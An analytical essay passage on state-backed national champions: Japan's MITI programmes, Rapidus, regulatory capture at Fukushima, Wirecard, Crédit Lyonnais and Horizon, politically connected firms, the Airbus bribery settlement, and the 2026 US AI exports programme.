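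Honda's story is good evidence that MITI misjudged how many carmakers Japan needed, but weaker evidence against state support, because Honda and its rivals all sold in a protected market. Japan restricted car imports by quota until 1965 and kept high tariffs for years afterwards. Ford and General Motors had dominated the Japanese market before the government forced them out in the 1930s, so protection probably mattered in the early postwar years. Passenger car production rose from about 165,000 in 1960 to more than 3 million in 1970.

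Okuno-Fujiwara thinks the most effective step may have been announcing when each market would open. The government delayed the opening for key industries as long as foreign pressure allowed, but firms knew it was coming and had to improve before then. The threat was credible because Japan had obligations to the International Monetary Fund and was joining the OECD, so a ministry that wanted to extend protection in response to its industry's lobbying had to overcome those commitments.

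### Computers

MITI also began with a plan for a single computer company. Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, attributes this partly to the finance ministry's reluctance to give large sums to several firms. MITI needed one state-sponsored enterprise, or something that looked like one, to justify its budget request. The manufacturers refused to give up control of production and sales, so MITI had to divide the plan into parts.

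Production stayed with the private firms. MITI and seven manufacturers set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) in 1961 to handle sales. IBM rented out its computers, which required a lot of cash because the rent came in over several years. JECC bought machines from the Japanese makers and rented them to customers, so the makers did not have to wait years for their money.

JECC relieved the makers' shortage of cash, but they still bore the risk of building a bad computer. Suppose Fujitsu spends 60 on a machine and sells it to JECC for 100, and JECC writes off 25 of the value each year. If the customer keeps it for four years, Fujitsu earns 40. If the customer returns it after two years, Fujitsu has to buy it back for its remaining book value of 50, and loses 10 unless it can sell the machine again.

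MITI paid up to 350 million yen towards a joint development project by Fujitsu, Oki and NEC. Their computer, FONTAC, never went on sale, but the three companies applied what they learned to competing products.

MITI protected Japanese computer makers heavily. It let IBM take its profits out of Japan only after IBM agreed to license its basic patents to Japanese makers and delay production in Japan by two years. MITI also obstructed imports, and public bodies gave Japanese machines priority. By August 1963, national universities had 20 Japanese computers and one foreign one. Japanese makers supplied 21% of new computers by value in 1961 and had overtaken foreign makers by 1968.

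When IBM launched a new range of computers in 1970, MITI tried again to consolidate the industry. It arranged the six remaining makers in three pairs: Fujitsu with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi with Oki. The government budgeted 34.1 billion yen for three years from fiscal 1972, and the programme continued until 1976. Each pair completed a new series, but the partners remained separate companies and often competed for the same customers. Japan fully opened the industry to imports and foreign investment on 1 April 1976, and the surge of foreign computers that some had feared did not happen.

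Fujitsu, which later owned ICL, did best. It had 16% of the installed computers by value in 1970, half IBM Japan's share, and by 1979 it had overtaken IBM in computer sales in Japan. It succeeded partly by building computers that could run IBM's software, and it eventually paid IBM hundreds of millions of dollars in a dispute over copying.

France and Japan both reserved public orders for domestic computer makers and restricted foreign rivals. But a French ministry that wanted a domestic mainframe had one main supplier, while a Japanese ministry could choose among six, and this competition may explain why protection did less damage in Japan. Another plausible explanation is that the Japanese makers were large electrical companies with profits from other products, whereas France's Bull depended on computers.

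### Aircraft and petrochemicals

Shimamoto compares computers with two industries in which MITI got more of what it originally wanted. In 1959 MITI set up the Nihon Aircraft Manufacturing Corporation to design and sell the YS-11, a turboprop airliner. Six firms built the parts. Nihon Aircraft paid them their costs plus a profit margin, as the defence ministry did for military aircraft. At a 5% margin, a firm earned 5 on a wing that cost 100, and 6 if the cost rose to 120.

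The six firms had no reason to cut costs and little reason to find out what airlines wanted. The company opened its sales department only after the first flight. Its accumulated losses exceeded its capital by fiscal 1969, and it lost another 14.5 billion yen the next year. The manufacturers refused to share the blame because they had only followed instructions. Japan gave up building airliners on its own and began making parts for Boeing.

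Like Airbus, the company controlled design, purchasing and sales centrally, but it was less attentive to airlines. The YS-11 suggests that central control helps only when the people in control have to care about customers.

In petrochemicals, MITI wanted a few large producers. It supported four firms in the 1950s, then had to admit five more. To stop further entry, it raised the minimum size of a new ethylene plant from 100,000 tons a year in 1965 to 300,000 in 1967. The established firms helped make this policy and welcomed it. Iwao Iwanaga, a former president of Mitsui Petrochemical, recalled that he had expected newcomers to "just back away" because of the cost.

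MITI had promised approval to anyone who met the standard, so firms that would have built small plants formed partnerships and built large ones. Tonen got approval for a plant with too little capacity at one stage of production, then asked to add more to correct the imbalance. MITI and the industry had also overestimated demand. When demand fell in the 1970s, Japan had far too many plants, and the companies formed cartels to scrap the excess.

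The established producers nearly captured the policy but did not get the closed market they wanted. Stigler's theory explains why they lobbied for the rule but not why it failed.

Shimamoto concludes that MITI did best when resistance forced it to limit its plans to particular functions and let firms keep competing. The computer case supports this, but three industries are too few to establish a general rule. Airliners may have been harder for Japan to make in 1960 than computers, regardless of how the industry was organized.

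### The VLSI project

In the next joint project, from 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba worked on how to make chips using very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting many more circuits on each chip. The government paid 29 billion yen of the project's cost of roughly 70 billion, and the companies paid the rest.

When rivals do joint research and every member gets the results, each has a reason to keep its best people at home and let the others do the work. Okuno-Fujiwara gives several reasons why this did less harm than usual. All five companies feared IBM's next generation of computers. They sent researchers to a shared laboratory, where colleagues could see who was contributing. They worked mainly on production methods, so they could share the results and still compete with their own chips.

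The project led to more than 1,000 patent applications, and many participants thought it had brought Japan level with IBM in chip production. The patents aren't strong evidence of value for money. If there were 1,000, each cost about 70 million yen, more than 40 times the average for private Japanese research, though a new way of making chips can be worth far more than an average patent. The companies' later sales are better evidence that they learned something useful, but the companies were also investing heavily on their own, so the sales don't show how much the project added.

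Subsidies paid for about 22% of the semiconductor industry's research from 1976 to 1979, but only 2.9% from 1980 to 1982, after the project ended. Five large companies with other sources of money could continue without MITI, which made the deadline easier to keep.

Firms that did not take part fared worse. Oki, the other major computer maker, was one of them, and it isn't clear whether MITI excluded it. Other firms could use the patents only after the United States had negotiated access.

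### The Fifth Generation computer

According to Okazaki, MITI announced in 1979 that the century of catching up was over and that Japan would have to create technologies instead of adopting Western ones. The Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, was MITI's most ambitious attempt to do this in computing. It aimed to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge, translate languages and converse with people.

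MITI founded an institute in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi, and eight electronics companies lent it researchers. The project cost about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. MITI wanted the companies to share the cost but ended up paying nearly all of it. Their reluctance was a warning sign, because the same companies had put up more than half the money for VLSI.

The institute committed to logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows. For example, if the programmer enters who everyone's parents are and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can list all the grandparents. A serious problem may require millions of these deductions. The researchers expected to reach useful intelligence by building machines that carried out many of them at once.

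They built such machines, some with hundreds of processors, along with an operating system and a programming language. This was a partial technical success, but the machines never came close to holding an ordinary conversation, and the companies found almost no market for them. Cheap general-purpose computers were improving so fast that specialised ones lost much of their advantage. MITI gave the software away in 1992 and closed the institute after a short follow-on project.

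Later advances in AI came mainly from neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules that people write. MITI correctly expected AI to matter but chose the wrong way to build it. Private investors made the same mistake in the 1980s, when many American companies selling rule-based systems failed. But private companies had tried several approaches, while the Japanese project had committed a decade of public money to one.

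The VLSI researchers knew roughly what they had to achieve because IBM and the chip industry had set the direction, while the Fifth Generation researchers had no leader to follow. Johnson's thesis looks more plausible for catching up with a leader than for working without one, and catching up produced most of the growth he wanted to explain.

### Competition at home

The projects differed in how many firms the government supported and whether they had to compete.

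| Case | Whom the government supported | Competition within Japan | What ended the support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | All makers, through import protection | About ten makers | Foreign pressure to open the market; quotas ended in 1965, tariffs in 1978 |
| Computers | Seven makers, later six in three pairs | Yes, for customers | Opening to foreign firms in 1976, though research aid continued |
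| YS-11 airliner | One company with six subcontractors | None | Heavy losses |
| Petrochemicals | Four producers, then many more | Yes, for permits and customers | Limits on entry failed, and help shifted to cutting capacity |
| VLSI | Five companies | Yes, outside the joint research | Fixed term, ending in 1980 |
| Fifth Generation | One institute using staff from eight companies | None within the project | Fixed term, ending in 1992, with a short follow-on |

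*Can Japan Compete?* (2000), by Michael Porter, Hirotaka Takeuchi and Mariko Sakakibara, compares 20 Japanese industries that succeeded internationally, including cars, cameras, robots and video games, with seven that did not, including civil aircraft, chemicals and software. Most of the successful industries had little government intervention and fierce competition at home. Subsidies, cartels and limits on competition were much more common in the unsuccessful ones.

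Porter and colleagues chose their cases by outcome, which is the usual objection to their work. Such a comparison can still be informative, but only if the cases in each group are typical of it. Doctors, for example, can learn that smoking is more common among people with lung cancer by comparing them with people who don't have it. Porter and colleagues picked well-known industries instead of drawing them at random, and with only seven failures, two or three unusual choices could change the result.

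As in the productivity studies, the government may have helped some industries because they were already failing. An industry with good prospects also attracts many competitors, so rivalry could be a result of success rather than its cause. The label "little intervention" is also debatable for carmakers, which received few direct subsidies compared with coal mines but had decades of protection from imports.

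In a 2001 statistical study, Sakakibara and Porter looked at a wider set of Japanese industries, so their results don't depend on a handful of chosen successes. They measured rivalry by how much companies' market shares moved from year to year, and found that industries with more movement had larger shares of world exports. Protected industries exported less. The study doesn't prove that rivalry caused the exports.

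Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3% in 1988 to 10% in 2019, according to *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光* (吳, 2026). A lack of domestic competition does not explain the early decline, since these companies had plenty of competition at home throughout it. Their main difficulty was that the industry had split between companies that only designed chips and companies that only manufactured them, such as Taiwan's TSMC, while the large Japanese firms still did both. A 1986 trade agreement with the United States also hurt them.

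Hitachi and NEC combined their memory-chip businesses into Elpida in 1999, and Mitsubishi's business joined later. The Japanese government put 30 billion yen into Elpida in 2009, but Elpida still went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it.

### Rapidus

Japan moved away from supporting particular industries in the late 1980s, partly because of American criticism. With Rapidus, which eight companies including Toyota, Sony and NTT founded in 2022, Japan has returned to something close to MITI's original plan for computers. Rapidus is a single company that manufactures chips designed by others, and its main backer is METI, MITI's successor. It aims to make 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced generation now in mass production, at its factory in Hokkaido.

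The government has committed about 2.35 trillion yen in research subsidies to Rapidus and bought 250 billion yen of its shares, about 2.6 trillion yen in total (some $16 billion). It plans to buy another 400 billion yen of shares by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). Before adjusting for inflation, the Fifth Generation project cost about 2% of the amount already promised to Rapidus.

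Rapidus had raised 424.95 billion yen in capital by June, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). The state had therefore supplied about 59% of it, though its share of the votes may differ. Private shareholders had put in about 175 billion yen, or 6% of the capital and subsidies combined, whereas companies paid 59% of the cost of the VLSI project.

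The new shares are meant to make it easier for Rapidus to borrow. It wants about 2 trillion yen from commercial banks and plans to list on the stock market in 2031, according to *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토* (권, 2026). Borrowing from several banks won't bring the discipline that Dewatripont and Maskin describe if the banks expect the government to cover any losses.

Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 and has made working 2-nanometre transistors, but has no commercial production. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company had 60 potential customers, none of which had committed to a large order. On 11 November, EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reported that the company still planned to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028.

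Three weeks later Rapidus postponed its high-performance AI chips, from which it had expected large orders, to fiscal 2028 or later. It still intends to start making simpler chips for uses such as cars and robots on time. It blamed the delay on customers who wanted more from AI chips, which meant reworking the design kit that customers need before they can plan a chip for the factory. But *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (环球网, 2026) also reports manufacturing problems, including slow progress on the memory cells built into each chip. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) had already described reports of trouble with these cells in November. The company's explanation may be true, but it is probably incomplete.

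The main argument for Rapidus is security of supply. Japan wants a domestic source of chips for AI and self-driving cars, and customers elsewhere might welcome an alternative to TSMC. The economic case for a single company is also stronger in chips than it was in cars. A leading-edge factory costs so much, and manufacturers learn so much from volume, that two Japanese entrants would probably both be too small. Rapidus will have no comparable rival in Japan, but it will have to win customers from TSMC and Samsung.

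TSMC is a strong precedent for state support, since Taiwan's government provided nearly half its initial capital in 1987. But TSMC began with older technology and was a new kind of company, a chip manufacturer that would not compete with its customers. Rapidus is trying to enter at the frontier, where TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in volume since the summer of 2026. Each year that Rapidus is delayed gives TSMC more experience and makes Rapidus's chips less advanced by comparison.

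The security argument can also justify almost any loss, because the value of a domestic supplier is hard to measure. The argument would be stronger if Japanese companies that want this security were willing to pay for it. The founding shareholders include large chip users, so a large, binding order from some of them would be better evidence of demand than the state buying more shares.

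## Inquiries and company data on champions and their overseers

METI, the ministry behind Rapidus, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until after the Fukushima Daiichi meltdown in March 2011. A government can favour a firm by watching it less closely. The evidence comes mainly from official inquiries and data on companies whose managers have friends in government.

### Fukushima

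After the meltdown, Japan's parliament appointed its first independent commission, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). NAIIC could demand documents, and it interviewed more than 1,000 people. In 2012 it called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that the people in charge should have foreseen and prevented.

The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was a regional monopoly with few foreign rivals, so it was not strictly a national champion. But Japan had promoted nuclear power as national policy since the 1950s, and the safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of METI. A second body, which wrote the safety guidelines, had also started inside an agency that promoted the industry.

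Kurokawa, who chaired NAIIC, and Ninomiya describe what this meant in practice in *Examining Regulatory Capture* (2018). Japan revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against them. In 2009, TEPCO's interim reports showed that four of the Fukushima reactors had very little earthquake protection. TEPCO then decided internally to postpone its final report from June 2009 to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcing but allowed the delay. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had not reinforced reactors 1, 2 or 3.

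The guidelines also left out the possibility of a long power failure, and so did TEPCO's emergency manual. A power failure was the first step towards the meltdown.

TEPCO had lobbied against stricter rules through the electricity companies' federation. It feared that they would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, presumably because a new safety standard would suggest that the old plants were unsafe. A later review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) quotes NAIIC's judgement that TEPCO had a large influence on its regulators.

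NISA had a partial excuse, since no law required operators to bring old plants up to new standards. But it was NISA's job to ask for such a law, and it didn't. That makes this a stronger case of capture than Pan Am's, where the regulators' motives are unclear. It's less clear that the missing reinforcement caused the meltdown. TEPCO blamed the tsunami, and NAIIC had only indirect evidence that the earthquake had damaged reactor 1 before the tsunami hit.

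Officials also had a personal reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Japanese ministries promoted their career officials in year groups, and when one member reached the top, the others usually retired, often in their fifties. The ministry then found them jobs, many in the industries it oversaw, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". METI counted 68 of its former officials who had taken top positions at 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years, including five at TEPCO, according to The Japan Times' *Utilities got 68 ex bureaucrats via amakudari* (2011). Toru Ishida, who had headed the agency that promoted nuclear power, became an adviser to TEPCO four months after retiring (The Washington Times, 2011). He resigned after the accident.

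Sixty-eight appointments work out at about one per company every nine years, which is a low rate. Still, even an official who had no interest in working for TEPCO could hurt a colleague's chances of a job there by being strict. A ministry with its own people inside a company can also use them to steer it, so the count alone doesn't distinguish capture from government control. NISA tolerated a delay of more than six years, which is better evidence of capture.

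Kurokawa and Ninomiya put much of the blame on Japanese culture, particularly lifetime employment and the pressure not to contradict superiors. That culture may have made things worse, but German and British overseers made similar mistakes without it.

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator under the environment ministry, and from 2013 operators had to bring old plants up to current standards. In 2018 Kurokawa and Ninomiya dismissed the changes as largely cosmetic. They had some reason to, since international reviewers had found in 2016 that inspectors still couldn't go wherever they wanted. Their judgement now looks too harsh, because in 2024 the new regulator refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart over a possible active fault beneath it.

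### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company, processed card payments for online shops. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, and a year later Chancellor Angela Merkel promoted its plans on a visit to China. Wirecard had diplomatic support but not the kind of subsidies that Airbus or Bull received. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. That was more than its total reported after-tax profit from 2010 to 2018, about €1.4 billion.

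Journalists and investors had been raising doubts for five years. Some of these investors were short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Short sellers therefore have a reason to look for fraud that other shareholders would prefer not to find, but also a reason to spread false rumours. The table lists the main allegations and how the German authorities responded. It is based on the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. BaFin is Germany's financial regulator, and FREP was a private panel that examined company accounts before BaFin could.

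| Date | Allegation | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2016 | An unknown research firm alleges fraud and money laundering | BaFin investigates short sellers |
| September 2016 | A whistle-blower questions the accounts | FREP finishes its examination in December and finds nothing wrong |
| January to February 2019 | The *Financial Times* reports forged contracts in Singapore | BaFin investigates possible market manipulation, asks FREP to examine the accounts and bans short selling of Wirecard shares for two months |
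| March 2019 | The *Financial Times* questions whether sales through partner companies exist | In April BaFin files a criminal complaint against traders and two journalists |
| October 2019 | The *Financial Times* publishes internal documents that suggest invented sales | FREP widens its examination, then waits for an audit that Wirecard had commissioned |

BaFin was right to consider in early 2019 that either Wirecard or its critics might be lying, but it moved much faster against the critics. It banned short selling 19 days after the *Financial Times* article, while FREP took almost 17 months to conclude that the accounts were wrong, and by then Wirecard was insolvent. BaFin had never before banned short selling of a single company's shares, and many investors took the ban as a sign that it trusted Wirecard. BaFin imposed the ban partly because prosecutors in Munich had passed on Wirecard's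 claim that it was being blackmailed.

Some of the delay had causes other than favouritism. FREP had only about 15 staff, and BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. ESMA found that the two bodies disagreed about which of them was supposed to deal with fraud. The false cash balances came to light in June 2020, when the banks that supposedly held the money told Wirecard's auditor that the documents confirming it were forged.

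ESMA also looked for pressure from the finance ministry, which oversaw BaFin. BaFin had sent the ministry at least 17 reports about Wirecard, 14 of them in 2019 and 2020, sometimes before it acted. ESMA thought this gave the ministry an opportunity to interfere but found no evidence that it had. ESMA had no full record of telephone calls between the two, so interference remains possible. BaFin's attitude to short sellers explains its conduct at least as well, because it had investigated them in 2016, before Wirecard joined the DAX.

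ESMA's review covered only the supervision of accounts. It didn't assess whether BaFin should have banned short selling or reported the journalists, the decisions that look most like protection of a national favourite. ESMA also wasn't an ideal judge of the ban, since it had approved it at the time. The review did criticise both bodies for missing or underestimating press reports about the accounts, so BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, went too far in complaining that ESMA had not looked into how BaFin handled the warnings in the press.

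### Crédit Lyonnais

The French state had owned Crédit Lyonnais since 1945 and was also its overseer. Under Jean-Yves Haberer, chairman from 1988 to 1993, the bank became the largest in Europe, bought stakes in French industrial companies and lent recklessly. Its Dutch subsidiary, for example, financed an Italian businessman's purchase of the Hollywood studio MGM. Crédit Lyonnais lost 6.9 billion francs in 1993 and 12.1 billion in 1994. The rescue cost taxpayers roughly 100 billion francs (€15 billion), more than three times the known support for Bull.

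An Assemblée nationale commission of inquiry reported on the bank in 1994, and the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, examined it afterwards. Both criticised the state's oversight as well as the bank's managers.

The Treasury, a department of the finance ministry, represented the state on the bank's board, and its director also sat on the commission that supervised French banks. Haberer had been director of the Treasury from 1978 to 1982, so Treasury officials were overseeing their former chief.

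Personal loyalty may have mattered less than money. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100 and has capital of 8 to absorb losses. If a strict supervisor finds that borrowers will never repay 3 of the 100, the bank's capital falls to 5 and its owner has to put in 3 to restore it. Supervisors of a private bank can demand this without paying for it themselves, but the Treasury's own ministry would have had to provide the money. Waiting another year in the hope that the loans would recover cost nothing at first.

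This conflict of interest doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. Jean-Claude Trichet, who ran the Treasury in those years, later stood trial over the bank's accounts, and a court acquitted him in 2003.

### ICL and Horizon

In 1996 ICL contracted to computerise Britain's post offices and let people collect welfare benefits with a card. ICL paid for the development and would earn fees once the system worked. By the end of June 1998 it had installed the system in 204 post offices, about 1% of the total. That July the subsidiary in charge, ICL Pathway (1998), described the government's choice as "either pay to have the system, or pay to cancel".

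Michio Naruto, vice-chairman of Fujitsu and chairman of ICL, warned the British ambassador in Tokyo that ICL would collapse if the project failed. The embassy's account, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu put pressure on UK government to sign off troubled Horizon project*, shows that British diplomats took the warning seriously and thought he meant it. The argument also reached the top of government, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has published a memorandum to the prime minister, Tony Blair, about a meeting with Naruto. A witness told the inquiry that one minister was responsible for both the Post Office and foreign investment in Britain, so that minister had a reason to keep Fujitsu happy as well as to get a good system.

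In May 1999 the government dropped the benefit card but kept the rest of Horizon. It announced the deal the day before ICL published its annual results. According to Computer Weekly's *How Fujitsu became a central part of the Post Office scandal*, many people thought this was meant to help ICL, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about £5 billion.

Concern for ICL probably influenced the decision, but there were other reasons to continue. Officials told ministers in *BA/POCL Automation* (1999) that independent experts had found the system viable. Roger Tabor, finance director of the business that ran the post offices, worried in *Review of POCL-ICL Pathway Deal* about tying the Post Office to ICL but still thought it right "on balance" to continue. Cancelling would also have meant a dispute over compensation, much as it would have with Concorde.

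The government also did not give ICL everything it wanted. ICL wrote off £180 million on the project. The Treasury was prepared for Fujitsu to withdraw, and its *Government stance on Fujitsu and ICL* (1999) includes a draft statement that ICL had been in breach of contract since 1997.

ICL was no longer British-owned by then. A former ICL executive agreed at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022) that Fujitsu had paid about £740 million for its stake in 1990 and had become the only shareholder in 1998. Ministers had to consider ICL's jobs, its other government contracts and relations with a large Japanese investor. A firm this important to a government can keep its influence after it stops being a national champion.

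Horizon had serious faults that made money appear to be missing. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, many on the basis of Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself. Its business depended on the system, and it relied on Fujitsu's engineers to tell the courts that the figures were sound. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chairman, found that Post Office bosses should have known of the faults but "maintained the fiction" that the data were always accurate (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

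The 1999 decision doesn't explain those convictions, because ministers chose to keep a late and expensive system, not to treat its output as infallible. English law also made matters worse from 2000, when courts began to presume that computer evidence was correct unless a defendant gave them reason to doubt it. The first volume of Williams's report dealt with the victims and their compensation (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*), so it did not settle why the government had kept Horizon.

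### Politically connected chief executives

Inquiries look at one firm at a time, and only after something has gone wrong. *The Cost of Political Connections*, by Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues, instead uses data on the individual plants of listed French companies to examine whether a company behaved differently when its chief executive had political connections, typically from having worked in government.

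The test relies on the timing of elections. As an invented example, suppose connected companies expand their workforce by 1% in ordinary years and 3% in election years, while other companies expand by 1% and 2%. Both groups grow faster in election years, but the increase is one percentage point larger at connected companies. The researchers then checked whether the extra hiring was concentrated in places where the election was close.

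In election years, politically connected companies created more jobs, opened more plants and closed fewer, especially in contested areas. *Politicians, Firms and the Political Business Cycle*, an earlier version of the study, found a stronger effect where the incumbent had more influence within their party. There was only limited evidence that executives favoured politicians of their own political side.

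This seems to have reduced the companies' profits. Connected companies were less profitable than others, and a company's profits fell when a connected chief executive took over. In the earlier version, Bertrand and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to higher labour costs. They found little evidence that the companies got subsidies or tax exemptions in return.

This is political direction rather than capture, because politicians benefited from the jobs in marginal districts while shareholders bore the cost. It's also firmer evidence than the Japanese figures on who received aid, which could reflect either direction or capture. Former officials may be poor managers, which could also explain the lower profits, but poor management doesn't readily explain keeping a plant open until after a close election.

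The companies may still have received favours that are harder to count, such as public orders or lenient regulation. In *Political Connections and Insider Trading*, Thomas Bourveau, Renaud Coulomb and Marc Sangnier looked for leniency by studying share trading by directors of French companies before and after Nicolas Sarkozy won the presidency in 2007. The president appoints the head of the regulator that oversees insider trading. After the election, share purchases by directors with ties to Sarkozy became better timed for profit, relative to other directors' purchases, and the connected directors were slower to disclose their trades.

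Bourveau suggests that the connected directors felt protected, according to Columbia Business School's *Inside game political donations and insider trading*. The evidence is indirect. These directors might have traded better because they knew more about government plans, although that wouldn't explain the late disclosures. The study also doesn't show that the regulator treated them leniently, though merely believing that it would could have had the same effect on their behaviour.

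Connections can therefore cost a company's shareholders money while protecting its directors. A government that appoints former officials to run its champions shouldn't assume that it will influence the companies without being influenced by them.

### How Airbus came to be punished

National champions are sometimes punished for misconduct. In January 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States to settle charges that it had used sales agents to bribe officials and airline executives around the world. France received about €2.1 billion and Britain almost €1 billion. The settlement pushed Airbus into a loss for 2019.

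The case grew out of public support for Airbus. Britain's export credit agency, which guarantees finance for foreign buyers, required Airbus to declare the agents it used. In 2016 Airbus admitted that some of its declarations were wrong or incomplete. The Serious Fraud Office, a British prosecutor, opened an investigation that summer, and French prosecutors joined the following year. In this case, Airbus's dependence on state support made it easier to investigate, because it had to disclose its agents to get that support.

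Foreign enforcement was probably the main reason that France took part so actively. American law reaches many foreign companies that pay bribes abroad, and in 2014 the French engineering company Alstom agreed to pay the United States $772 million. In 2016 France passed a law that let companies settle corruption cases without a conviction. A conviction might have shut Airbus out of public contracts. The new law let prosecutors punish the company without that risk, which gave them less reason to hold back and gave Airbus more reason to cooperate.

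France's shareholding was also small, at 11%. The state indirectly bore about €0.4 billion of the settlement as a shareholder and collected €2.1 billion as an enforcer. A fine on state-owned Crédit Lyonnais would only have moved the state's own money.

Britain handled a similar case differently. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into Saudi arms sales by BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, after the government argued that continuing would damage Saudi cooperation against terrorism. American prosecutors pursued BAE anyway, and in 2010 it pleaded guilty to making false statements and paid $400 million. That same year, a whistle-blower reported suspicious payments by a British subsidiary of Airbus, but the subsidiary didn't plead guilty until 2021. It was working under an agreement between the British and Saudi governments, so the British state was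 a party to the business that prosecutors were investigating.

These cases suggest that an independent foreign prosecutor makes it much harder to protect a champion. They don't show how often that happens, since undiscovered bribes never become cases. Airbus paid agents for years before anyone stopped it.

### When scrutiny weakens

Governments order inquiries after disasters, so the cases leave out both strict overseers who prevented a disaster and favoured firms that came to no harm under a lenient one. If half of all large firms had an overseer that also promoted them, we would expect to find that arrangement in about half the disasters even if it made no difference.

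The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator, but its operator, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. Weak regulation had left each company to decide how high to build.

Inquiries can also reflect their sponsors' interests. Japan's cabinet, its parliament, a private group and TEPCO each produced a report on Fukushima. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares the four and finds some bias in each, but broad agreement on the main problems. That agreement makes the account of what went wrong fairly reliable, but it doesn't show how much more often things go wrong at favoured firms.

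With so few cases, we can judge each proposed reason for weak scrutiny only by how well it explains what overseers did. METI and the French Treasury were each responsible for both promoting and overseeing companies. That conflict explains much of their weak scrutiny, because being strict would have hurt their other aims. It explains less about Wirecard, because BaFin was not responsible for promoting technology companies.

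In all four cases covered by the inquiries, overseers relied on the company for information. TEPCO assessed its own earthquake protection, Crédit Lyonnais valued its own loans, Wirecard commissioned the audit that FREP waited for, and Fujitsu vouched for Horizon. Nearly every regulator has to start with what the company tells it, so what separates good oversight from bad is whether the overseer also looks for a second source. Directly asking the banks that supposedly held Wirecard's cash could have exposed the fraud years earlier. Ministers made Concorde's forecasts harder for anyone else to check by keeping them from Parliament.

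There is less evidence that overseers treat critics as enemies of the nation. The complaint against the journalists comes closest, but BaFin's stated concern was market manipulation. Kurokawa and Ninomiya describe a different problem, pressure not to dissent within Japanese organisations. The Post Office treated people who complained about Horizon as thieves. These overseers did share a habit of judging critics by their supposed motives instead of checking what they said. Short sellers were right about Wirecard's accounts, even though they wanted its shares to fall.

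Outsiders often got further than the official overseers. Newspapers pursued Wirecard, and 555 people who had run post offices sued the Post Office and won a judgment in 2019 that Horizon had been unreliable. Neither group needed a ministry's permission to begin, whereas the Serious Fraud Office could investigate BAE only while it was willing to resist the government's objections.

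## How governments support frontier AI companies in 2026

The US Commerce Department helps American AI companies sell abroad and decides which of their products may leave the country. Japan's METI had a similar double role when it promoted and regulated nuclear power. Commerce mostly helps the companies by promoting their products, speeding up paperwork and introducing them to public lenders. France and Japan put public money directly into companies that develop AI models, but much less than private investors have put into the American ones.

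### The American exports programme

President Trump ordered the programme in July 2025. The order commits the government to supporting the use of American AI around the world and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from "our adversaries" (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had 90 days to set up the programme and began taking applications on 1 April 2026.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group of applicant companies to offer a complete package with five layers: chips and other data-centre equipment, data processing, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as health care. A company can belong to several groups.

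The department had received 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, three times as many as it had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials were already warning that they had too few staff for this kind of commercial diplomacy. The department had meant to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, which would have been late September for the last applicants. It named the first 33 groups on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

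The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the planned "national champions" included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. That was the newspaper's phrase; the department calls its decision the "designation" of export packages. The department's rules use the term "National Champion Enterprises" for foreign companies. A foreign company can supply most of the hardware or the AI models in a package only if the package is for its home country and the Secretary of Commerce thinks the arrangement serves American interests. For example, France's Mistral could in principle supply the model in a package for France, but not in one for Germany.

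### What selection brings

A selected package goes on a menu that American diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. The group can also get any of several kinds of help, including introductions and lobbying by US officials, a place at the programme's events, faster review of export licences, and referral to federal lenders. The department doesn't guarantee any of this help, or that the group will get a licence or loan, and it can support a competing group or a company outside the programme instead.

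The conditions mainly concern nationality.

- The lead company must be American and can't be the subsidiary of a foreign parent.
- At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, though the department can make exceptions.
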